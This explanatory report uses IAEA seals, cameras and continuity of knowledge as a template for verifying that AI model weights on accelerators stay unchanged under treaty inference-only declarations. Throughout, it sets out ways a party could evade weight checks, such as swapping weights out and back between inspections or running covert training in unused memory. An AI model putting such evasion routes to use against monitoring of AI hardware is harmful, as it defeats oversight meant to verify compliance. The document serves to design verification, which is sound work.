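# IAEA seals and continuity of knowledge as a template for checking that AI model weights are unchanged

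## What nuclear safeguards and weight checks each try to establish

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes to check that states do not turn their material into weapons. Its inspectors cannot be at every site all year, so they measure the material, seal it, leave cameras running, and return later to confirm that nothing has moved. Researchers who study how states could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence are interested in this method because some agreements would raise a similar problem. After checking an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) on a computer, an inspector would need to know whether the computer had held the same weights ever since.

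### How nuclear accounting works

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state declares the amount, type and location of its material. Plant operators keep accounting records, the state sends reports to the IAEA, and inspectors check both against their own measurements. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), absolute assurance is impossible, so the agency seeks credible assurance and relies on the risk of early detection to deter cheating.

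The accounting goes area by area. A material balance area is a plant, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. At the end of each period, often about a year, the operator takes stock and works out the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

Take a plant that starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. The books now show 105 kg. If the stocktaking finds 104.8 kg, then MUF = 100 + 20 − 15 − 104.8 = 0.2 kg. (In the full version, "receipts" and "shipments" cover every increase and decrease, including plutonium that forms in a reactor and material that decays.)

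Whether 0.2 kg matters depends on the form of the material. Accounts at plants that process powder, liquid or gas never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. For uranium fuel fabrication, the IAEA expects a relative uncertainty of 0.3 percent, or about 0.3 kg on 105 kg, so a 0.2 kg gap is within the expected range. For plutonium reprocessing, the figure is 1 percent. At most reactors and fuel stores, the material stays in countable items such as fuel assemblies, so MUF should be zero. Any other result points to a problem that someone has to investigate, perhaps only a bookkeeping mistake. Model weights are more like fuel assemblies than powder, because a copy either matches the original bit for bit or does not.

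A material balance relies on measurements taken on particular days, so the IAEA uses containment and surveillance (C/S) to cover the time between them. Containment means structures or containers that prevent anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected, usually with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened them. Surveillance means information that inspectors or recording devices collect about what happened between inspections. Together they maintain continuity of knowledge, the unbroken assurance that an item verified earlier is still the same item in the same state. This saves inspectors a good deal of work. For example, some power reactors run for about 18 months between refuellings. If the core has stayed under seal since the last verification, inspectors can do a yearly check from the operator's list of fuel, without verifying the fuel itself until the core next opens.

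Besides diverting nuclear material, an operator can misuse a declared plant. The IAEA gives the example of someone irradiating undeclared uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor and then removing them to obtain plutonium. This could happen while every declared fuel assembly stayed in place.

### An inference-only declaration

Declared AI hardware raises much the same worry. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in response to data. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and ordinarily only reads the weights. Several proposed agreements would restrict training and permit inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants AI development halted until it can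 proceed safely. The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility.

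The same accelerators, the specialised chips that data centres use for AI, can usually do both training and inference. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms notes that a state may claim to use its chips only for inference, and that other states then need a way to verify this. The draft leaves the method open, with options ranging from resident inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to re-running declared workloads. One possible arrangement is an inference-only declaration, in which a party names a set of accelerators, states which models they will hold, and promises to use the accelerators only to run those models. Training changes weights and ordinary inference does not, so unchanged weights are evidence that the party has kept its promise.

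Weight checks are imperfect evidence of whether a party has complied with the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, a party could lawfully do a little further training on an old model, so altered weights would breach its declaration but not necessarily the treaty. Unchanged weights don't rule out a violation either, because the chip holding them may have been used to train something else in the rest of its memory.

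Whether weights stay fixed during inference also depends on the hardware design. *Mutable Inference* (2026) describes an accelerator designed to learn while it runs. It can store more than one complete version of a layer's weights, write updates to a spare version, and keep making predictions with weights up to two updates old. An operator of such hardware could not truthfully promise that the weights would stay unchanged.

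### Provers, verifiers and hashes

Writers on AI verification borrow two terms from cryptography, calling the party whose hardware is under scrutiny the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a prover that might gain from breaking the rules but would do so only if it could still appear compliant. An undated working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, assumes that, in the worst case, the verifier is a rival government trying to steal the prover's weights, code and data. A check therefore has to work without giving the verifier the model.

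During use, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to each accelerator. Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so operators split the weights into shards, each a list of millions or billions of numbers, and put one shard on each accelerator. Checking a model therefore requires checking every shard.

The basic tool for checking weights is the hash, a short fingerprint of data, commonly 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the data changes the hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find different data with the same hash. A prover can publish the hash of its weights on the first day without disclosing the weights. The published hash is a commitment to those weights, because a person or trusted machine later given access to them can recompute the hash and compare.

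A prover could record the hash of the weights once and send it at every inspection, regardless of what its accelerators were running. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and asks for the hash of the nonce and the weights together, which nobody can compute in advance. To check the answer, a machine the verifier trusts must do the same calculation on a copy of the weights. A correct answer shows that the prover had access to the weights when it replied, but not that they were in the accelerator, since they might have been on a separate disk.

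### Four things "unchanged" can mean

When somebody asserts that the weights on an accelerator are unchanged, the assertion may cover any of these claims:

- The right model is present.
- The model is unaltered now.
- The model has been unaltered throughout.
- Nothing else is present.

A weight check can confirm that the right model is present only if the prover committed to the right model. If a state secretly trains a forbidden model, publishes its hash as that of an old model, and loads it, every later comparison will succeed. To rule this out, someone must establish that the committed model is one the agreement allows, for example by examining its training history. The nuclear counterpart is the first measurement, which establishes that the drum under the seal contains uranium and not sand.

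A check that a model is unaltered now must establish what memory contains at that moment, even if the model was correct when loaded. *SILK* (2026) proposes checking data as an accelerator reads it, because after hardware authenticates a model on loading, someone with access to the memory or its connections can still modify the data before the chip uses it. In treaty verification, that person may well be the owner.

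Two successful checks a month apart do not show that the weights stayed unchanged in between. The prover could copy the declared weights to a disk, train another model on the accelerators for three weeks, and put the originals back before the inspector returned. Showing that the model has been unaltered throughout would require ruling out this kind of temporary substitution. This is the AI version of continuity of knowledge, and it is also where the nuclear comparison is weakest, because data can leave and return without any physical trace.

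The claim that nothing else is present corresponds to the case of the reactor with the hidden uranium targets. An accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory might hold a declared shard that fills 50. The shard could stay unchanged all year while the other 30 gigabytes serve a forbidden training run. The claim is never literally true of a working machine, because inference also needs memory for intermediate results and a running record of the text so far. The verifier therefore has to establish the weaker claim that everything in memory besides the weights is there for a permitted purpose.

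For a ban on training, what matters most is the history of the weights and what the rest of the memory contains. A verifier who knows only that the right model is present and intact today learns which model the prover can serve, but very little about what the accelerators did last week.

### How the nuclear comparison entered AI governance

Two 2023 papers that cite each other brought nuclear verification into the discussion in some detail. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed non-proliferation treaties, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and nuclear test bans, and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type. Some earlier systems did worse. Early IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed a weapon despite inspections.

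Baker saw secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent as the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying rules on large-scale training, but concluded that preparation could reduce each to a level that nuclear arms control had coped with. Governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. They would also need to set up an initial, incomplete verification system with the authority to close its gaps quickly once there was political will. Baker added that states gave AI security a fairly low priority and would probably not tolerate verification as costly as in the nuclear case.

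Shavit proposed firmware on each chip that would interrupt work at random moments, copy the shard of weights in memory to the prover's own storage, and save a hash of the shard where the prover could not alter it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each hash, the prover would have to produce a record of the training that produced those weights, and the two sides would test that record without exposing the model.

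The sampling arithmetic shows why this might be practical. Suppose a prover owns 100,000 H100s and secretly goes past the permitted limit by as much computation as Google used to train its PaLM model, about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in 30 days it needs roughly 990 chips, or 0.99 percent of its stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it saves at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent. A randomly chosen chip therefore carries incriminating evidence with probability q ≈ 0.0094. To find at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors need a sample of

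n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

chips. For p = 0.9 that gives about 244 chips every 30 days, or some 3,000 a year. Shavit also estimated the effort for the whole world, assuming 10 million faster chips and a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP: around 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector that is 232 inspectors, and the IAEA had 280 in 2021.

Shavit wanted to detect illicit training, but called inference a particularly straightforward case, because inspectors could verify snapshots of the weights in a similar way. On an inference-only accelerator, every snapshot of a given shard should produce the same hash. Taking the snapshots at random times helps establish that the model has been unaltered throughout, since a prover who knew the schedule could swap in the expected weights just before each one. The snapshots are much weaker evidence that nothing else is present, because they cover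 only the regions of memory that hold weights, and Shavit could only sketch ways for the firmware to identify those regions.

Later writers on AI verification have cited the IAEA's equipment more readily than they have adopted its terminology. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals as precedent for continuous monitoring of AI chips. AMC Insights (2026), which compares the monitoring provisions of past treaties to draw lessons for AI, found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The term "continuity of knowledge" does not seem to have become established in AI verification, even in work that clearly uses the idea.

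No one appears to be running such a system, either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judged that the vast majority of the approaches it surveyed first needed years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) said that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal post about verifying inference, names three measures, any one of which might be enough to slow covert training substantially. Two of them are wiping the accelerators' memory every few minutes and proving what more than 95 percent of their computation was used for. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of the thresholds.

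Other assessments are more optimistic. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of computing resources between training and inference among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that verifying AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort and new monitoring hardware on site. These views conflict less than they seem to, because roughly estimating how a country divides its chips between training and inference establishes far less than proving that one accelerator has held the same weights, and nothing unexplained alongside them, since the last inspection.

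## How tamper-indicating seals work

The IAEA defines a seal as a device that joins the movable parts of a containment, such as a drum and its lid, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the containment. Seals let an inspector find out, perhaps years later, whether somebody has got in. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), a handbook of inspectors' tools, they do not provide physical protection and were not designed to. The most common kind hangs on a loop of wire that anyone with cutters could get through in seconds.

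Inspectors seal hatches, containers of nuclear material, important plant equipment, and their own cameras, samples and working papers. They may also seal material they have not yet measured, to "freeze" it until they can.

### The container, the wire and the seal

The IAEA treats a seal as one part of a sealing system, which also includes the containment around the material and the means of attaching the seal, often a wire. Inspectors must examine all three before concluding that the material inside is the same material in the same state.

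Suppose an inspector measures a drum of uranium powder, threads a wire through the lid and rim, and joins the ends of the wire in a seal. If the seal is intact a year later, nobody has opened it. But somebody could have cut into the side of the drum, taken the powder and repaired the hole without affecting the seal. They could also have cut the wire, opened the lid and rejoined the wire. An intact seal is therefore evidence about the contents only if nobody has breached the drum or cut the wire.

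The container can be the hardest of the three to check. The IAEA designs its own seals and can build in features that show damage, but a storage cask is large, made by someone else, and marked by welds, dents and rust that may have nothing to do with tampering. The agency's laser mapping system scans part of a container and builds a three-dimensional image of its cracks, pits, corrosion and dents. Inspectors compare this with an earlier image to see whether anyone has cut the container open and welded it shut. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that inspectors used the system in 2024 on casks of spent reactor fuel in Canada. A related laser device identifies individual cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process, by the microscopic texture of their steel.

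At some storage facilities, the IAEA can use a "laser curtain" that detects anyone entering a defined area instead of sealing every cask. By the end of 2024 it had laser curtains at five facilities in four countries. The area around the casks effectively becomes the containment, and the inspector relies on the curtain having worked the whole time.

### The life of a metal cap seal

The IAEA has used the same basic seal since the 1960s. It is a copper and brass device about the size of a coin, with a base and a cap that snaps onto it. Its life goes like this:

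1. Before the seal leaves headquarters in Vienna, staff scratch the inside and smear solder on it, which leaves a random pattern. They photograph the pattern and keep the image.
2. At the plant, an inspector passes a multistranded wire around or through the item, brings the ends together in the base, and snaps the cap on.
3. The seal stays in place for anything from a few months to several years.
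4. An inspector returns, checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire, and takes the seal and wire away. If the container has to stay closed, the inspector attaches a new seal.
5. At headquarters, staff open the old seal, compare the markings with the photograph, and look for signs that anyone has opened or altered it.

The scratches and solder that identify the seal are inside it, so a person would have to open the seal to copy them. The IAEA designed the cap so that any attempt to open the seal would leave detectable damage.

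The weakness of this arrangement is that the inspector cannot fully verify the seal at the plant. The IAEA acknowledged in 1977 that inspectors in the field could not tell a genuine metal seal from a counterfeit. They could see that a seal was undamaged, but it had to go back to headquarters in Vienna to be authenticated by comparing photographs taken through a microscope.

Examining the seals also takes a lot of work. Heidi Smartt, who develops seals at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the material in a metal cap costs perhaps a dollar, but that examining the returned seals occupies about two IAEA staff. She said the agency uses around 18,000 seals a year. If her staffing and usage figures are right, each examiner checks some 40 seals per working day. Smartt also called the search for tampering "relatively subjective",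 since examiners handle the seal and judge whether anything looks or feels wrong.

### Seals that inspectors can check on site

In the 1970s the IAEA began looking for seals that an inspector could check without removing them. One result was the COBRA seal, which replaces the metal wire with a loop of many plastic optical fibres. When the inspector closes the seal, its body encloses the two ends of the loop and the fibres form a random pattern. The inspector shines a light into the loop, and a camera records the pattern of bright fibre ends. On every later visit an inspector takes another picture and compares it with the first. The version in the 2011 handbook also has metal flakes in its plastic body, which fall at random during moulding and show up in the same picture.

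Staff photograph the metal cap before it leaves Vienna, but the COBRA seal has to be photographed after it is closed on the container, because closing it creates the pattern. Opening and reclosing the seal should therefore produce a different pattern, and cutting the loop would break the fibres that carry the light. The same photograph can thus be used to check both the seal's identity and whether it has been opened. *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, a 2014 IAEA photo essay, reports about 1,000 COBRA seals in the field. They cost around a hundred dollars each.

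Ultrasonic bolts make it easier to check a seal's identity separately from whether someone has tried to open it. Inspectors use them under water, for instance on containers in spent fuel pools, where they replace one of the ordinary bolts in the lid. Each contains randomly arranged metal discs, which reflect ultrasound in a pattern unique to that bolt, and a separate pin that breaks when anyone tries to remove the bolt. An ultrasonic reader can still recognise the discs when the pin is broken, so the inspector knows that this is the original seal and that somebody has tried to take it off. An inspector would learn less from a missing or shattered seal. Radiation does not affect these bolts, and they can last for decades.

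The newest passive seal, meaning one with no electronics to monitor it, is the field-verifiable passive seal. The IAEA began using it in 2022 and intends it to replace the metal cap entirely. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, and needs no tools, batteries or maintenance. Unique patterns etched into its parts identify each seal. An inspector attaching one takes three reference photographs with a special reader, which sends them to headquarters with a record of the seal's location. On the next visit, an inspector photographs the seal again and the reader compares the images on the spot. The reader also shows who attached the seal and when, which inspectors used to record by hand.

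The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) doesn't explain what happens when somebody opens the seal, and refers only to "tamper-indicating design features". The agency may well prefer not to be more specific. It has been replacing its old seals gradually, and both old and new kinds were still in use in mid-2025.

### Seals that keep a log

All the seals described so far are passive. They can show that somebody opened them, but not when or how often. This is inconvenient if a plant has legitimate reasons to open a container between inspections, because each opening would use up a seal and require an inspector to be present.

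Active seals deal with this by recording every opening and closing electronically. An early prototype, which the IAEA described in 1977, displayed a code that changed with time in a sequence known only to the inspector. The inspector could telephone the plant, have someone read out the code, and tell from it whether the seal had been opened. The agency's first working electronic seal dates from the late 1970s. Its successor, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), sends a pulse of laser light around a fibre-optic loop about eight times a second. If the light stops arriving, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stays open. The fibre is nine thousandths of a millimetre thick and can run for more than a kilometre. When the handbook came out, the IAEA knew of no way to splice the fibre between two pulses.

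The loop of an electronic seal can open and close any number of times without damage. The evidence of opening is in the seal's log, so the log must be protected from alteration. The EOSS holds secret cryptographic keys, which identify it the way scratches identify a metal seal. It uses the keys to authenticate the data it sends, roughly by attaching a code that only a holder of the keys can compute. Someone who changed an entry, or built an imitation seal with a clean history, could not produce the right codes.

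The keys then need protection, because an attacker might try to extract them by opening the housing. Microswitches inside detect the housing being opened, and a foil of very fine wires lining the whole interior detects drilling. If either is triggered, the seal erases its keys. An emergency battery with a life of about ten years ensures that it always has enough power to do so. After the keys are erased, the seal cannot authenticate anything, and an attacker who never had the keys cannot restore them. So even in an electronic seal with strong cryptography, trust in the log depends on a physical barrier that nobody should be able to breach without destroying the keys.

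Inspectors can read an electronic seal at the plant or, if the state has agreed, remotely. They can link up to 32 seals in a chain. Plant staff or national officials may attach a seal if an IAEA inspector verifies it before anyone removes it. Each seal costs a few thousand dollars, and the main batteries of the EOSS last two years. A replacement, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, was authorised in 2022, and by mid-2025 the IAEA had deployed it at eight facilities in four countries. The new seal's name suggests that it uses asymmetric cryptography, in which the key that checks a message cannot be used to forge one.

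### Why the damage has to be permanent

Someone who has secretly opened a seal can try to hide this by restoring the seal or swapping it for another that looks the same. A good seal therefore has to be permanently damaged when opened, so that it can't be reused, and uniquely identifiable, so that a new seal can't pass for the original.

Permanence comes from physical processes that are much easier to run forwards than backwards, such as breaking a pin. A prototype from Sandia makes this unusually easy to see. It contains beads soaked in L-DOPA, a chemical found in the human body, which reacts with oxygen to make the brown pigment melanin. When somebody damages the seal, or pulls out the wire loop, air gets in and a brown stain spreads from the damaged spot. It may be visible within an hour and is very obvious within a day. The researchers insisted on a reaction that would not reverse, so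 that putting the seal back into an oxygen-free atmosphere would not remove the stain. For identity, they mixed beads of different colours into a random swirl. (Sandia followed the IAEA's published requirements for passive seals, but the agency is not a customer.)

A seal's identity depends on a similar difference in difficulty. A random scratch is easy to make and photograph, but it is very hard to make a second scratch that matches the first under a microscope. A photograph of the markings is therefore useful for checking a seal but almost useless for forging one. It serves roughly the same purpose as a published hash of model weights.

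A permanent change also means that the inspector does not have to be there when it happens. As one of the Sandia researchers pointed out, the stain has to appear before the next inspection, but how long before does not matter. A broken pin is still evidence a year later. One look at a seal can therefore cover all the time since the last visit. Two matching hashes of a model's weights cannot do this, because the weights could have been changed and then restored in between. A seal that could heal itself after being opened would have the same weakness.

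A seal can reveal access, but not what happened to the material. An inspector who finds a broken seal does not know whether someone removed the material, replaced it, looked at it, or accidentally broke the wire with a forklift. To find out, the inspector has to verify the material again.

### How many seals inspectors check

The IAEA verified 26,000 seals in 2023 and 23,600 in 2020. These are annual totals of the seals that inspectors and headquarters staff checked, not the number in place on any given day.

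The foreword to the IAEA Bulletin gives a 2021 figure of about 27,900, which covers seals of every kind. An article in the Bulletin about the new passive seal gives "over 17,000" for passive seals only. Nuclear Engineering International repeats the smaller figure but leaves out the word "passive", so the two figures appear to conflict.

The remaining 10,900 or so would be active seals if the Bulletin was using the IAEA's standard division into active and passive. The article may have meant only the small metal seals it was discussing, in which case the remainder also includes some fibre-optic seals. Figures from 2009 show a similar balance, although they divide seals by how they were verified. That year staff verified 19,662 seals after detaching them and 8,532 in place, so about 70 percent had to come off the container first. The field-verifiable seal should greatly reduce that share.

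### Looking for weaknesses

Someone with enough time, skill and knowledge of a seal's design may be able to defeat it without leaving evidence that an inspector would notice. The IAEA has to plan for opponents with all three, because the party with a reason to cheat may be a state that has national laboratories and months alone with the seal between inspections. Even for the EOSS, the agency claims only that tampering is extremely difficult.

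The IAEA's main precaution is the vulnerability assessment, a formal evaluation of a device's security by the agency, outside experts or both. It is part of the process for authorising equipment. According to the handbook, an independent body examines every authorised sealing system to make sure that weaknesses are mitigated, because inspectors rely on seals so heavily. The body is presumably independent because designers tend to test for the attacks they have already thought of. Neither the handbook nor the *Safeguards Glossary* includes the results, so an outsider cannot use them to judge how long a particular seal would resist an attack.

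The agency also redesigns its seals. When it made its admission about counterfeits in 1977, it also described the fibre-optic and electronic seals it was developing in response. By 2011 it was working on a laser technique to read the natural surface texture of each metal cap, which would make copies harder to pass off and reduce examiners' errors. It was also working on an electromagnetic probe to find breaks in the wire. For the field-verifiable seal, the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, which covers 2022, describes twelve months of work in which staff designed and assessed thousands of variations, destroying some in tests. Cost is another reason for redesign, and the stated advantage of the latest electronic seal over the EOSS is a better lifetime cost.

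Redesigning a seal fixes only the weaknesses that somebody has found, so the IAEA also tries not to depend on one device. Where material would be difficult to measure again, it normally applies two containment and surveillance measures, such as a seal and a camera, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. In the year to June 2025, it approved such a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil. The two measures need to have different weaknesses. Two seals of the same design on the same lid would give much less protection, since anyone who had learned to defeat the first could probably defeat the second.

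## Cameras and the doctrine of continuity of knowledge

A seal is useful only while its container stays shut. But operators have to refuel reactors, load casks and move fuel between buildings, and during this work there is nothing to seal. The IAEA monitors much of it with cameras and radiation detectors that run whether or not an inspector is there.

### Measuring first

*Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* (Finch, Chernikova and colleagues, 2018) cites a definition of continuity of knowledge under which information about the material must be uninterrupted and authentic, and there must be enough of it to conclude that nobody is diverting the material. The paper treats continuity as an outcome that inspectors have to attain before they can maintain it. Attaining it requires measuring the material, because a camera can show that a cask has not moved but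 cannot show that it contains fuel.

Suppose inspectors measure 400 spent fuel assemblies, the bundles of metal pins that contain a reactor's uranium, in a storage pond in January. Continuity of knowledge is the assurance that the assemblies there in October are the same ones, and that none has left in between. Other measures provide different kinds of assurance. Accountancy establishes how much nuclear material the assemblies contain and whether the total agrees with the operator's books. Physical protection, such as fences and guards, keeps thieves out, but does little to reassure other countries if the state they are worried about employs the guards. An inspection shows what is in the pond on one day.

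The IAEA lists "borrowing", a form of temporary substitution, among the ways to conceal a diversion of nuclear material. The operator brings in material from another plant to replace what is missing and returns it after the inspectors leave. Even a perfect measurement during the inspection would not reveal this, but a camera or radiation detector at the door can record the borrowed material arriving and leaving.

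### What the agency uses it for

Containment and surveillance spare inspectors repeated measurements and help them avoid counting the same thing twice. An operator who is one drum short could let inspectors count a drum in the first room, then wheel it into the third while they are busy in the second. A seal on each counted drum, or a camera in the corridor, would expose this. Inspectors also seal their own equipment and samples, because they can't rely on a measurement if somebody could have tampered with them.

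"Freezing" unmeasured material under seal is a stranger case, because there is no knowledge yet to maintain. If someone measures the contents a month later, the result also holds for the day the seal was applied. Similarly, a verifier can record a hash as a commitment to a model's weights and examine the model later, provided that the prover cannot change the weights in the meantime.

### How often to take a picture

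In early 1976 the IAEA had about 60 optical surveillance systems, many of them built around commercial film cameras. Richter, in *Containment and Surveillance*, recalls that inspectors sometimes had to develop the film in their hotel bathtubs. Some later models held 7,200 frames, enough for 50 days at one frame every ten minutes.

The current equipment, the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), is digital but still takes separate pictures. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, the interval between them ranges from one second to ten minutes or more. Stills use less battery power than continuous filming and are easier to process.

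Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a set of training slides, states that the interval between pictures must be shorter than the fastest possible removal of the material. Inspectors also need two pictures of a moving item to tell which way it is going. If lifting a cask and taking it out of view takes at least 20 minutes, a picture every ten minutes will show it moving twice. That makes 12,960 pictures in 90 days, whereas one picture per second would make almost 7.8 million. Long intervals are acceptable in a store because moving anything heavy requires a crane. Cameras in enrichment plants record more often. For model weights, the equivalent of the crane is the data connection to the accelerator, and replacing a shard might take seconds.

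Inspectors can't look through millions of pictures, so software picks out those in which something moved, and inspectors compare them with what the operator reported doing. A camera can also be set to record only when something triggers it, such as a change in the scene, a signal from a radiation detector or the opening of an electronic seal. Richter found that triggering could cut the number of pictures by a factor of up to 20. But someone who can stop the trigger from firing can also prevent the picture from being taken, whereas a camera on a fixed interval doesn't depend on a trigger.

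Surveillance works best in places where little happens. In a quiet store, any movement of a cask needs explaining, but in a busy hall dozens of legitimate movements might look like a removal. A camera also cannot distinguish a full cask from an empty one, so inspectors often combine the pictures with data from radiation detectors to establish whether something radioactive went past and what it was.

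Cameras can also cover the delay before a surprise inspection. Sandia helped ABACC, the nuclear inspectorate that Brazil and Argentina share, build a system that took pictures in rapid succession during this delay. Up to two hours could pass between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival at the right part of the plant.

### Trusting the pictures

An operator who can't avoid the camera might try to replace its pictures. The IAEA authenticates camera data to establish that they are genuine and came from a particular device, and encrypts them so that outsiders can't read them. It needs both because encryption alone does not prove where a picture came from.

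Sandia prefers digital signatures for authentication. The camera signs each picture with a secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the matching public key. This would expose a forged or altered picture, but an operator could still delete genuine pictures or replay last week's pictures of an undisturbed store. To prevent this, the camera has to sign each picture together with something that changes every time, such as the date or a running number. A nonce serves a similar purpose in a challenge to AI hardware.

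If the camera signs the picture, the data can pass through ordinary commercial computers and over the internet, because any later alteration would be detectable. If a separate computer signs it, the IAEA has to protect the cable between the camera and that computer. In 2013 it used metal conduit for this, which inspectors examined by eye, and Sandia thought a better method was needed.

Because the camera signs data internally, its signatures are only as trustworthy as the physical barrier around the keys, as with electronic seals. The NGSS has a secure core that holds the optical sensor, the most important electronics and the cryptographic secrets, with an active mechanism to detect tampering. The IAEA has added further physical protection around this core, and the system uses three layers of cryptography.

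Even a perfect camera signs its image of whatever is in front of it, including a large photograph of a full store. A second camera at another angle, or a radiation detector, makes that deception much harder.

### When the record has a gap

Cameras break, lights fail and batteries run down, so safeguards equipment produces state-of-health data, which report its working condition and any sign of tampering. If the state has agreed to remote transmission, the IAEA can receive these reports regularly and arrange repairs. Without them, a camera that failed the day after an inspection might leave a gap in the surveillance record until the next inspection.

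If the lights in a fuel store go out for six hours, identical pictures from before and after do not show that nothing moved, because six hours may be long enough to exchange a real assembly for a dummy. The gap does not prove that anyone cheated, either. But unless another device covered the store during the gap, the old measurement no longer establishes what is there, and someone has to verify the material again, as with a broken seal. States can also create gaps deliberately, as North Korea and Iran have done by ending the agency's camera coverage.

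Very short gaps may not matter. If a removal takes 20 minutes and the camera takes a picture every 10 minutes, a 30-second power loss between two pictures doesn't affect what the inspector can detect.

### Two measures at once

When the IAEA uses dual C/S, such as a seal and a camera on fuel that is hard to measure again, both measures must give a positive result, according to Finch and colleagues, so one cannot serve as a spare for the other. If either gives a negative result, continuity is lost.

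To see the effect, suppose a cheat has a one in ten chance of defeating the seal unnoticed and, independently, a one in ten chance of defeating the camera. The chance of defeating both is one in a hundred. The cost is a greater risk of losing continuity by accident. If each device has a 2 percent chance of breaking down during the year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent. (These figures are only illustrative. As Richter points out, it is not possible to calculate a probability of detecting diversion for a facility where nobody makes regular quantitative measurements.)

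A more lenient rule could give some credit to an intact seal when the camera beside it has failed. This would avoid some remeasurement, but a cheat could then attack one device and pass the damage off as a breakdown.

### A cask from pond to store

Suppose a reactor's spent fuel has cooled under water for about five years and is ready for dry storage a few kilometres away. An inspector first checks the fuel in the pond, and all the later steps depend on this check. Irradiated fuel glows blue in water, so the inspector can use a viewing device held directly above the assemblies to distinguish fuel from other objects. Inspectors can also use other instruments to look for missing pins.

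The operator then lifts the assemblies into a cask. The cask is open, so a camera has to show that the assemblies going in are the ones the inspector checked. Once the operator has welded the lid, inspectors map the weld with a laser and attach their seals. From then on, anyone who wants the fuel has to get past a seal or cut through metal.

For the journey, the IAEA can mount a battery-powered neutron detector on the cask. The detector runs for up to eight weeks and would show a change in the contents. At the store, a camera covers the row of casks. An inspector may also run a seal between the cask and something immovable. If that seal is intact, the cask has not moved, and inspectors do not have to lift it to check for a hole in the bottom.

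A year later, an inspector reviews the pictures, checks the seals, scans the weld again if necessary, and compares the results with the operator's records. If everything agrees, the inspector can treat the measurement made in the pond as still true of the cask without measuring the fuel again.

Operators put fuel into thick-walled casks that they do not intend to open for stocktaking. If there is a discrepancy, they might have to return the cask to a pond or shielded cell and cut it open to measure the fuel again.

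### Fuel that nobody can measure again

Even that remedy is unavailable after final disposal. In October 2026 Finland granted the waste company Posiva the world's first licence to operate a repository for spent fuel. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), the licence allows 6,500 tonnes of uranium, which would fill about 3,300 canisters with roughly two tonnes each. Spent fuel is typically about 1 percent plutonium, so each canister would contain around 20 kg of it. The IAEA considers that 8 kg may be enough for a nuclear explosive.

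According to World Nuclear News' *Trial run at Finnish encapsulation plant completed*, Posiva will pack the fuel into copper and cast-iron canisters and place them in clay-lined holes off tunnels 400 to 450 metres underground. It plans to dispose of up to 60 canisters a year, continue into the 2120s, and then fill in the repository. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Concerns when designing a safeguards approach for the back end*, which covers a similar project in Sweden, does not foresee anyone physically verifying the fuel once it is in the repository.

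The last measurement therefore has to be very good. Finland has developed two stacked instruments that measure an assembly under water at the same time. The first uses gamma rays to image a cross-section of the assembly and can detect a single missing pin. The second measures how readily the fuel multiplies neutrons. Rimppi explains in *Non Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel* that it compares two neutron counts, one taken with a cadmium shield between the fuel and the surrounding reflecting material. Cadmium absorbs slow neutrons that would otherwise bounce back into the fuel and split more atoms, so the ratio of the counts indicates how much fissile material is present. The whole measurement takes about five minutes.

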